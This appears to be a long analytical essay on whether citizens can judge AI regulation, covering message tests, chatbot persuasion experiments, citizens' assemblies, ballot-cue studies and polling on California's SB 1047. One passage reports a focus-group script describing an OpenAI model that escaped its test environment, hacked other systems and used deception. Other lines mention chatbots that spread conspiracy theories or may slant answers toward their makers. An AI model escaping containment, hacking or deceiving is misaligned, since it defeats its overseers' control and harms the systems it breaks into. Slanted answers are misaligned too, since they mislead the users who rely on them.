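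Campaigners test messages to find out which ones win support. To learn whether a message informs people, they would need to test it on both rules that work and rules that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of voters support each of two AI bills, one helpful and one harmful.

| | Support for the helpful bill | Support for the harmful bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 45% | 45% |
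| After a message that only persuades | 55% | 55% |
| After a message that informs | 55% | 35% |

Citizens who get the message that only persuades pass both the helpful bill and the harmful one, while those who get the message that informs pass only the helpful bill. A test that measured support for the helpful bill alone would give both messages the same score.

Message tests on AI risk can't distinguish the two either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages were most and least compelling. Respondents chose from four at a time, so they couldn't praise them all. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about human extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want stronger safety rules, conclude that campaigners should raise everyday worries first and use the resulting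 public pressure to win rules against larger risks.

This may be good campaign advice, but the ranking doesn't show how likely extinction is, and a parent's fear of chatbots that befriend children doesn't show that testing for bioweapons works. A voter who demands "action on AI" because of jobs could as easily support a useless bill as a helpful one. Trippenbach and colleagues openly explain that vivid cases make people overestimate how often something happens, and they favour stories of real harms "regardless of how common they may be".

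Campaigners disagree about the best message. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises them to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public.

A persuasive message can also be informative. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people registered their reactions while listening to a script. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, participants heard how an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and used deception. The August script had a much larger effect. Most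 participants hadn't known about the incident, and many were horrified.

The conservatives' reaction is defensible, because the three executives benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, whereas other people can check an incident. But Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not account for the whole improvement. One incident is also better evidence that a danger is real than that a particular law would reduce it. In July, participants had supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so their support can't have depended much on whether the policies would prevent one.

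Some focus group participants asked the right questions about the policies. Liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Some conservative men pointed out that rules for American companies wouldn't bind China, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Both groups were thinking about how others would react to a rule, a step that most students left out in the laboratory votes. Focus groups can't show how common such thinking is, but these comments show that some people do it without training.

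People can also become more certain without becoming better informed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk after the event and nobody lowered it. The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. Confidence rose across the audience, even among people whose estimates stayed the same. The newcomers may have learned something important, or they may have been persuaded because it was the first good speech they had heard on the subject. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had no comparison group and there was no agreed level of risk to check the estimates against.

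Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, have registered an experiment that is closer to teaching. They plan to show 1,500 people a short video and then check that viewers understood it. Some will learn how technology can replace workers, others how it can make workers more productive, and the rest about an unrelated idea in economics. All will then answer questions about AI regulation and other topics. The check can show that people learned the lesson, but each of the main videos explains only one of two real effects, and a voter needs to know which is larger.

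### Chatbots as policy advisers

A citizen who won't read a bill can ask a chatbot to summarise it, list the objections and answer follow-up questions. Chatbots are also very good at changing people's minds. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose which positions to argue and spent an average of eight hours on paid preparation. In text conversations, they moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than in a control group. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

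This weakens one of the few tools laypeople have for judging a dispute between experts, which is Goldman's test of who answers objections better. A chatbot can give a fluent answer to almost any objection, on whichever side it is told to take. If it would win an argument about a rule whether or not the rule would help, the win is not evidence for either side.

Whether a conversation with a chatbot helps a citizen depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested persuasion on questions of economics, not AI policy, and treated the view of most academic economists as correct. They chose six beliefs that conflict with that view, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, and found that 93% of the Americans they first recruited held at least one. In the main experiment, 2,144 people had a short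 conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Of those who weren't warned about bias, 34% abandoned their belief or switched to the economists' position. Some might have given a different answer the second time anyway, but probably fewer than a third would have.

The chatbot moved people towards the economists because the researchers told it to. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite other experiments in which chatbots spread conspiracy theories and others in which they reduced belief in them. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

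Nobody could give a chatbot the equivalent instruction for AI policy, because specialists have no settled view on which rules work. A model's own judgement can't reliably fill the gap either. In *TASTE*, the best model agreed with safety researchers about research proposals only 60% of the time. A chatbot is more useful for questions whose answers a citizen can check, such as which companies a bill covers or when they must report an incident. It can also set out the strongest case on each side, which matters because a voter who asks only for the case in favour is likely to be persuaded by it.

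OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading chatbots and would have to obey many of the proposed rules, so they have an interest in how their chatbots answer voters' questions about liability or a pause. None of these experiments set out to test whether chatbots' answers favour their makers' positions. A developer caught slanting answers could lose customers, but answers could also favour the company unintentionally, for example because the people who trained the model shared the company's outlook.

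Calvert's argument about biased advisers also applies to chatbots. If a company opposes a bill, an answer from its chatbot that the bill would work is more informative than one that matches the company's position. Voters can also put the same question to rival companies' models. This helps most when a rule would favour one company over another and least when all of them would dislike it. The models may also share mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text.

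Warning people about bias could do harm as well as good. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Participants also wrote more and argued harder. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so those who heeded the warning ended up further from the economists' view. Participants who read only that AI models can be biased in various ways, and that companies try to correct this, were easier to persuade than those warned of a bias against their party.

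Gallegos and colleagues found that it made little difference whether people thought a human or an AI had written a message. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that it did matter whose side the adviser seemed to be on. This fits Lupia and McCubbins's model, in which listeners believe speakers who seem both to know the answer and to want what the listeners want. In these experiments, people responded to signs of the adviser's loyalties even though those signs gave them no information about whether the advice was correct.

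### Experiments that pay people to be right

Participants in the AI experiments gained nothing by reaching a correct view. Giving people real choices may not change this. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* asks participants to divide $100 between four organisations, which reveals what they care about but doesn't reward accuracy. The experiments that do pay for accuracy come from economics, and include the votes on games with a known best policy and two studies of whether people can pick the better adviser.

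In *The Expert and The Charlatan* (2020), Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues gave 272 students in England 11 multiple-choice questions about economic policy. They counted an answer as correct if at least 70% of a sample of academic economists agreed on it. After answering each question, the students saw the answers of two computerised advisers. The "Expert" was right 85% of the time in most sessions. The "Charlatan" always gave the most popular answer from an earlier trial with laypeople, which was right on six of the 11 questions. The students knew that one adviser was more accurate, but not which one.

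They then chose one adviser to answer all 11 questions for them. In the paid sessions, each correct answer earned 80 pence, so choosing the Charlatan cost a student about £2.70 on average. Later, they went through the questions again, learning the correct answer after each one and switching advisers if they wished.

| What students knew about the Charlatan | Chose the Expert at first | Chose the Expert for the last question |
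|---|---|---|
| Only its overall accuracy | 15% | 46% |
| Its accuracy and how it picked its answers | 28% | 52% |

Students seem to have trusted the adviser who agreed with them. They got fewer than half the questions right themselves, so a highly accurate adviser would have agreed with them only about 40% of the time. The Charlatan, which gave popular answers, would have agreed about 63% of the time. A student who realised this would have picked the adviser who disagreed with them more often. Most students didn't, even after the researchers explained how the Charlatan worked. Feedback helped, but slowly. About half the students quickly switched to the adviser with the better record. The rest gave their first choice extra weight, and a few never abandoned it.

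Members of the public also did badly. In *`Identify the Expert'*, people in England and Wales chose between an adviser who was always right and one who always gave the popular answer. Fewer than half picked the one who was always right. Another group also learned how many questions they had answered correctly. This should have made the task easy, because someone who got four right knows that a perfect adviser must agree with exactly four of their answers. This group did better, but still chose the expert less than half the time. People who judged the advisers from a stranger's answers and score did no better than this group, so overconfidence seems to be a bigger problem than reluctance to admit mistakes.

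Rational ignorance doesn't explain these choices, since most participants had money at stake and all the information was in front of them. The task was harder than real life in that the advisers gave no reasons and had no credentials, but easier in that participants knew one adviser was more accurate and the students eventually saw the correct answers. Voters choosing between advisers on an AI bill have neither advantage. If an adviser says that a six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI by six weeks, almost everyone will think that sounds right, and they won't be shown the correct answer later.

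Researchers could still pay people for accuracy about some parts of AI policy. They could ask what a bill requires and check the answers against its text, or ask how many incidents companies will report in a law's first year and pay once the figures are published. They could then test whether a briefing, a chatbot or a party label made the answers more or less accurate, though accurate answers wouldn't prove that someone can recognise a helpful policy.

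## What citizens conclude when given time, information and experts

People in a survey experiment usually think about a policy for a few minutes. In organised deliberation, participants have hours or days to read a briefing, discuss the policy with each other and question experts. The standard of correctness here is informed opinion, so these exercises can show whether people change their minds as they learn more, but not whether the policies they end up favouring would reduce harm.

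### Two ways to deliberate

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Organisers poll a random sample of people and give them a briefing. Participants then discuss it in small groups, question a panel of experts and answer the same poll again, without having to agree on anything.

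Fishkin presents this as a cure for rational ignorance. He told Democracy Community that each participant has "one voice in a small group of 10" instead of one in millions, so it is worth paying attention. Stanford's online version uses software to run the discussions, limit speakers to 45 seconds at a time and prompt quiet people to talk.

A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, and its members have to write recommendations together. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual process, in which organisers invite a random sample of the population, hold a lottery among those who accept, and bring the winners together to learn, deliberate and advise policymakers. The smallest versions have about 15 members and last a day or two. An assembly can propose something its organisers never thought of, whereas a poll only measures support for the options it lists. But an agreed text may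 not show how many members had doubts.

Opinions about AI can also change without any deliberation, as opinions on local data centres did in 2026. A good deliberative poll therefore surveys a control group, which answers the questions both times but doesn't deliberate:

effect of deliberating = participants' change − control group's change

If support for audits rises from 60% to 72% among participants and from 60% to 65% in the control group, deliberation accounts for seven points of the participants' 12-point rise.

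### What participants concluded about AI

Technology companies have paid for some of the largest exercises. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated and 1,108 others formed the control group. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, helped organise that forum.

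According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants in the 2025 forum favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. During discussion they became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask for approval before acting. Requiring approval is sensible, but it works only if people read what they are approving, and someone who gets 30 requests a day may soon approve them all without reading them.

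In a deliberative poll on AI in public services, participants also became more willing, after learning about the proposed uses, to let AI contribute to decisions about where to settle refugees, how to help unemployed people into work, and parole. The poll had a control group, so the news is unlikely to explain the change. Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses Fishkin's lab, summarises the poll on its *Science and Technology* page.

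At the Harvard event on AI and human extinction, by contrast, most newcomers to the subject left more worried than they arrived. The two audiences and the questions they were asked differed in many ways, but the results suggest that learning about AI doesn't always push opinion in the same direction. The effect may depend on which part of the subject the organisers choose to teach.

Neither of these events asked people to assess a law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, came closest. It covered Colorado's AI act, which concerns algorithms that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a home, not frontier models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the act would give people turned down by such a system a statement of reasons, a chance to correct their data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. The organisers recruited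 202 people nationally and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

These samples can detect only large effects. In the national sample, a difference of less than about nine points between the final answers of participants and the control group could easily be due to chance. In the Colorado sample, the threshold is about 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after the discussions is somewhat more precise. The Colorado law was also changing while people discussed it. Government Technology reports that legislators had postponed it from February to June 2026, and that a working group later proposed a new framework.

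A cheaper method is to brief a large sample and skip the discussion. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a survey of 1,202 adults in mid-2025. Respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each proposal before giving an opinion. The University of Maryland, which runs the programme, reports that many found the argument that regulation could harm innovation convincing, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals. About three-quarters of Republicans and Democrats also wanted the United States to work for a treaty against weapons that kill without human control.

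This is better evidence than an ordinary poll gives that people still support regulation after hearing criticism of it. But respondents read each objection once, in neutral surroundings, and never had to choose among the five proposals.

### One question, from survey to proposal

In November 2025 a citizens' assembly met at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the assembly in enough detail to follow one question, how the state should oversee AI, from start to finish.

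The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 completed a survey and 177 volunteered to spend four days over two weekends discussing AI. A weighted lottery picked 40 of the volunteers to match the population as closely as possible in age, sex, education and politics. The weighting worked fairly well for education, but it couldn't correct for interest in the subject, since all 40 came from the 2.5% of contacted residents who had volunteered.

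In the opening survey, 70% of respondents agreed that public authorities should keep AI development within strict limits, and 12% disagreed. They agreed much less on who should be in charge. The Swiss government came first with 31%, but 27% said they didn't know. American polls also show broad support for oversight and uncertainty about who should provide it.

On the first day, members heard a talk on how AI works and discussed regulation with two members of parliament. After more expert hearings on the second day, they sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the third day, they cut these to five, one of which was the role of the state. On the last day, they drafted proposals and voted on the wording.

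They asked for a new federal office to define and carry out a national AI strategy, and for politicians, experts and citizens to assess together how well it was working. They also called for legislation and an independent body to audit whether providers and users of AI follow good practice.

So the assembly was more specific than the survey, because it named institutions. But it didn't say whether the new office could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, or what would happen to a company that failed an audit. Those details largely determine whether such bodies reduce harm. The EPFL AI Center gives no vote counts, so anywhere from 21 to all 40 members may have supported the office.

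In the survey, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but the assembly's proposals barely address this worry. The preamble asks for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, yet no proposal calls for safety tests before release or restrictions on the most powerful models. Members may have thought that Switzerland could do little about American and Chinese companies. They may also have heard little about the danger, since the opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects.

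### Learning or following

At the end, 39 of the Swiss members completed a questionnaire, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before. They might have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they might have deferred to the experts they had spent four days with and adopted their outlook. There was no control group, and even a standard one could only have shown whether the event changed people's minds, without separating these two explanations.

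A second control group helps a little to show which part of a deliberative event changed people's views. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a deliberative poll of more than 700 Californians on the state's future, had one control group that watched the video briefing and another that didn't. If all three groups start with 50% support for a rule, and end at 50% without the video, 58% with only the video and 61% after the full event, then the video accounts for eight points, and the discussions and experts together account for the other three.

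Organisers would have to vary the experts to tell whether participants were learning from them or deferring to them. They could let half of the groups question a specialist who thinks a pause in AI development is unworkable, and the other half a specialist who wants one. If the two halves reached very different conclusions, much of the change in opinion at an ordinary event would presumably depend on who was on the panel. Organisers could also ask participants to apply what they had learned to a rule nobody had discussed. Someone who understands why companies might evade a testing law should be able to spot the same weakness in a tax.

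Deferring isn't necessarily a mistake, and people who have questioned an expert for an hour have more evidence about whether to trust them than people who have only seen a job title. Moore (2020) argues in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* that philosophers have drawn too sharp a line between sharing an expert's reasoning and judging the expert from outside. Laypeople can learn a field's language well enough to question its claims, even if they could never do the work. They may also know things the experts don't. After the Chernobyl disaster, British government scientists studying fallout on Cumbrian sheep failed to recognise what the local farmers knew.

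Members can probably learn to ask an AI safety researcher good questions in four days, but it is less clear that they could tell whether an answer is good or merely fluent.

### Who chooses the experts

An assembly's organisers find the experts for its members. Like any layperson, the organisers have to judge credentials, interests and track records, but they have months to do it and can ask rival camps what is wrong with each speaker. Journalists have a similar job, and the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) admits in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that reporters often can't assess what their expert sources tell them.

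The usual safeguard is to balance the information participants receive. The Program for Public Consultation has experts from each side check its briefings and arguments. For the forum on AI agents, academics and civil society groups vetted the materials, and some also answered participants' questions. Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also uses panels of experts with competing views, as in the Meta forum described in its *Navigating the Future of AI*.

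Balancing a panel of speakers on AI is hard because there are more than two sides. An organiser who invites an executive opposed to a pause and a forecaster in favour of one has left out everyone who expects AI to develop as gradually as electricity did. Adding a third speaker gives that view a third of the time, however strong or weak the evidence for it is. Even when each side gets a fair hearing, citizens can be misled if all the speakers share a mistake.

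The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents in its questionnaire that those worried about AI include "people who are directly involved in developing AI". This is true and relevant, but the wording also encourages people to defer before they have read any arguments.

EPFL organised the Lausanne assembly and supplied its main expert, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, who gave the opening talk and spoke again the next day. The assembly later asked for lasting public funding for AI research. Its examples included EPFL, which it named first, and Apertus, a Swiss AI model that EPFL helped to build. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which shows that they trusted their hosts but not that the hosts were neutral. Many Swiss people already trusted universities, with 57% of those surveyed having high trust in them to handle AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology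 companies. The members may well have wanted public research anyway, and a separate association designed and ran the discussions, but a proposal to fund the organiser is weak evidence of what other Swiss citizens would conclude.

Organisers also choose the subject. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions, on how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should build agents at all, or which laws should bind them. An executive at Cohere, one of the companies involved, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". One of the groups that vetted the briefing, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, had also joined the forum as a partner, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. In Canada, a series of youth forums covered chatbots, information integrity,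 data privacy and age checks, but its *Report on the Online Participation* at least includes a chapter on topics the forums had left out.

*From Clicks to Consensus* cites research showing that elites can't easily manipulate such panels through the way they frame an issue. This finding is reassuring about party slogans, which members can recognise and discuss, but an omission from the briefing is harder to notice and affects every member in the same way. Organisers could reduce the risk of omissions by letting opposing campaigns choose some speakers and letting members call their own witnesses.

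### Consultations that anyone can answer

Governments more often ask for written comments from anyone who cares to send them. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations on AI. The United States asked about models whose weights anyone can download, Colombia about a plan for ethical and sustainable adoption, and Australia about responsible AI in general.

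| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Replies per million people | about 1 | about 1.4 | about 19 |
| From individuals | 74% | 1% | 36% |
| From universities and research groups | 8% | 58% | 15% |
| From companies | 9% | 25% | 24% |

(The Australian percentages cover the 447 replies that the government published. Colombia's form sorted people by the sector they worked in, which partly explains why it recorded only one "individual".)

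None of the three governments publicised its consultation widely. All provided some background material, but Aaronson and Moreno judge that it wasn't enough to prepare ordinary citizens to comment. Australia made the most effort, with a virtual town hall for 345 people and several smaller meetings.

Aaronson and Moreno also found little sign that officials had used the comments or told people what became of them. They see this as a missed chance to build trust, and recommend regular online town halls and better outreach to groups who seldom reply. But a government that followed the comments closely might have done worse. A third of the individuals who replied to the American consultation were anonymous, and they strongly favoured open models. Officials couldn't know whether these people represented the public or only enthusiasts. Choosing participants by lottery solves that problem much better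 than wider outreach would. Officials can still explain which arguments in the comments they accepted, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on how many people sent it.

### Whether other citizens should follow a panel

A voter with no time to study an AI bill might adopt the conclusion of a well-run citizens' panel. Its members started out knowing about as little as the voter, and have since heard objections that the voter hasn't. Few of them have a career or a company to protect, and because they are chosen by lottery, a lobbyist can't buy a place on the panel. On questions of value, where experts have no special authority, a panel can at least report what a cross-section of the public decided after thinking about it.

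Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that governments and companies could rely on a panel too. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone would rather catch a stag together, but each hunter will settle for a hare if the others seem about to give up. AI companies would prefer a shared slowdown if they trusted their rivals to keep to it. Evaluators hired by the companies can't provide that trust, so Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as a witness that all sides would believe. The assembly would still depend on evaluators to find out what was happening inside each company, so it could make an honest finding more credible but couldn't detect a violation the evaluators had missed.

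Deferring to panels has a general limit, because a panel that says a testing rule would work is mostly passing on what its experts said. The voter is then indirectly deferring to those experts. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies should say what society values and how much risk it will accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether officials kept to them. It suggests leaving the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, because that work needs speed and sometimes secrecy.

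A small panel can misrepresent the public even on questions of value. If 60% of the public would support a measure after deliberating, a randomly drawn panel of 40 still has about a 13% chance of producing no majority for it. With 500 people, the chance is negligible. A voter might also want to know what the members who share their politics concluded. In Lausanne, only three of the 37 members who gave their political position placed themselves clearly on the right, far too few to represent right-leaning voters.

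Adding members to a panel wouldn't protect against a bad briefing, since they would all share its errors. Two panels with different organisers and experts would be more useful than one panel twice the size.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against deferring to panels at all. She says that members stop being typical citizens once they have deliberated, so their resemblance to the public is no longer a reason to follow them. Citizens who obeyed a panel would accept a decision whose reasons they had never considered. Defenders can reply that people follow a doctor's advice without sharing the doctor's reasons, but a doctor has authority because of medical knowledge, and a panel's authority comes largely from being like the public.

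Involving far more people would answer part of Lafont's objection. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation through the leading chatbots, then online discussions between people, then citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums. She accepts that chatbot users don't represent humanity, that a few companies would control the process, and that the models summarising the responses may reflect more extreme values than most people hold. The first stage would reach hundreds of millions of people, but they would answer much as they do in a poll, without having heard from anyone who disagreed.

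Voters can get some of the benefit of a panel's deliberation while still judging for themselves. If the panel publishes its reasons, the arguments that changed members' minds and the objections of those who voted against, a voter can read in ten minutes what took the members four days to work out. The voter still partly defers to the panel, because they trust it to have found the arguments that matter.

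## What happened in real votes and bills

In November 1988, Californians had to decide 29 statewide propositions without a four-day briefing. Five were rival plans for car insurance, which was expensive and getting more so. The insurance industry sponsored two and ran a $60 million campaign, then the most expensive in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103*. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader backed a third plan, trial lawyers a fourth, and a dissident insurance executive helped to sponsor the fifth. Neither political party had claimed any of them, so voters couldn't rely on party labels.

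Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used this ballot to test whether a cue can substitute for knowledge. Los Angeles voters leaving the polls filled in a questionnaire about which of the five measures would do each of four things: introduce no-fault insurance, give good drivers a discount, limit lawyers' fees, and stop insurers from setting prices by neighbourhood. The questionnaire also covered the insurance industry's position on each measure.

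Lupia used the votes of people who knew both the facts and the industry's position as the standard for correct voting. The table shows how far the other groups' votes differed from theirs, in percentage points.

| Measure and sponsor | Knew the industry's position but few facts | Knew the facts but not the industry's position | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, trial lawyers | 0.5 | 20 | 28 |
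| 101, dissident insurer | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 103, Nader | 0.6 | 13 | 49 |
| 104, insurance industry | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 106, insurance industry | 2 | 26 | 35 |

People who knew little except what the insurers wanted voted almost exactly like the best-informed voters. Many of them presumably supported what the insurers opposed. People who knew neither the facts nor the insurers' position differed from the best-informed voters by 49 points on Nader's measure, the only one that passed. Knowing the insurers' position even seems to have helped voters more than knowing what the measures would do.

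Lupia counts voters as competent if more information wouldn't have changed their choice, even if another policy would have worked better. If the best-informed voters were wrong about Nader's plan, the cue helped others make the same mistake. People who knew the industry's position may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as by following the campaign more closely.

The knowledge test was also easy to pass, because it gave marks for leaving wrong answers blank. Many people who ticked boxes at random would have counted as well informed. If only ticked answers count and wrong ones lose a mark, the gaps in the first column grow to between three and eight points. For voters who knew neither, the gaps are between 11 and 36 points, so the cue still made a large difference.

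The result might have been weaker elsewhere in the state. Shortly before the election, the Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* reported that Nader's plan led by 50% to 34%, but the plan won only narrowly. Outside the Los Angeles area, the insurers' advertising persuaded many people that the plan might raise their premiums, even though insurers were an easy cue to read and these voters had good reason to distrust them.

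### When endorsements don't help

Other scholars later cited Lupia's study as proof that voters routinely make up for ignorance with endorsements, although Lupia had warned against this conclusion. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, surveyed 1,066 people in North Carolina and 1,165 in California before votes on same-sex marriage, term limits and a tobacco tax. They ran 15 tests of whether knowing about an endorsement affected people's votes, and found an effect in only seven, though it was often large in those cases.

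Ballots don't usually print endorsements, so voters can use only the ones they have seen and remember. Burnett and McCubbins add that many campaign groups choose names that hide whose interests they serve.

In another study, knowing the cue made no difference. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, describes interviews with 1,002 San Diego voters in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made utilities generate half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. The utilities backed a campaign against it that spent almost $30 million. Early in the interview, voters said whether they wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills, and several minutes later they said how they had voted.

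The researchers counted a vote as correct if it matched the voter's stated preference, and 26% of votes didn't. Voters who knew that the utilities opposed the measure, or who knew what it required, did no better than those who knew neither. Most of the mismatches came from people who favoured renewable energy, 36% of whom voted no. Only 12.5% of those who didn't favour it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues suggest that people vote no to protect themselves when a measure is complicated.

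They also admit that Proposition 7 may have been badly designed, in which case some of the 36% may have understood it best. An AI law would raise the same doubt. Someone who wants companies to test their models but votes against a testing bill may be confused, or may have noticed that the bill is easy to evade.

People can misread endorsements as well as miss them. *Conservationism is not Conservatism* found that most interest groups' endorsements didn't help people work out how their representatives had voted, and that people didn't know what positions the groups took. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, found that people often assume a group that praises their representative shares their own views, even when it wants the opposite. An AI campaign group's position is harder to guess than an insurer's, because a name that mentions responsibility and innovation could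 belong to either side.

### What SB 1047 required

Pollsters asked Californians at least six times about SB 1047, the AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener that reached their governor in 2024, but the public never voted on it. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ calculations to train. It also covered some modified versions if another company had spent $10 million or more on them.

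Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, test for catastrophic dangers, report safety incidents to the state, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused serious harm or was about to endanger the public. To win, the state would have had to show that the developer had ignored its own plan or that the plan fell short of the industry's best practice, as The American Prospect explains. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

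California's SB 1047 would not have required AI companies to get a licence. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which supported the bill, pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and wouldn't need permission to train or release a model.

### Famous scientists on both sides

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton supported SB 1047 and LeCun opposed it. A voter who wanted to follow the most distinguished scientists would therefore have found them split two to one, and the two supporters had worked on similar ideas for decades.

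Bengio, Hinton and their co-signatories wrote that AI could help people attack infrastructure or build weapons, and that some catastrophic risks might arrive within years. They thought the bill asked for the "bare minimum". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. VentureBeat reports that he attributed this to their inexperience and to their overestimating how far ahead their employers were.

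The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) raised a different objection in a commentary for Fortune, arguing that companies would stop sharing their models if they could be blamed for what other people did with them. Universities and small firms, which can't afford to train such models, would then lose access. Bengio (2024) replied to Li in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* and called the bill a measured first step.

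Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning research team, also opposed the bill. Critics quoted by Fortune (2024) found its language too vague and disliked its focus on models rather than how people use them. In *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, 228 signatories, many of them professors, warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change.

The supporters' case also had a weak point. Bengio, Hinton and their co-signatories wrote that large companies had already promised to take many of the measures in the bill. The bill would therefore have achieved little unless pressure from rivals would have led those companies to break their promises. A safety researcher at a leading company told The American Prospect that voluntary rules work only until AI gets close to human level, and that competition then overrides them.

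### Six polls on one bill

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which a plurality opposed SB 1047, while every other poll found a majority in favour. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording of the poll the Chamber promoted. Respondents first read that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs in five years. They then read that the bill would create an agency to decide how companies could develop AI, could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and might drive companies out of the state, but they read no argument in its favour.

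The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which supports strict rules, ran most of the other polls. After critics complained about the wording of its polls, it wrote a new survey with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results. The table compares them with the Chamber's poll, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*.

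| Date in 2024 | What people were asked to consider | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | The bill as then written | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | A new agency, fines for start-ups and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | The wording agreed with Ball | 62% | 25% |
| 13–14 September | Prominent supporters and critics, with their arguments | 48% | 33% |

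The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came from the bill's own language. But the bill didn't apply to small start-ups unless they were spending enormous sums on a model, so the people who opposed it in that poll were judging a different law. The result for the wording agreed with Ball falls between the institute's two earlier figures, which suggests that the institute's own wording hadn't inflated support by much. (The sixth and seventh results come from its poll in late August and one for a sponsor of the bill in May, which found 70% and 77% support.)

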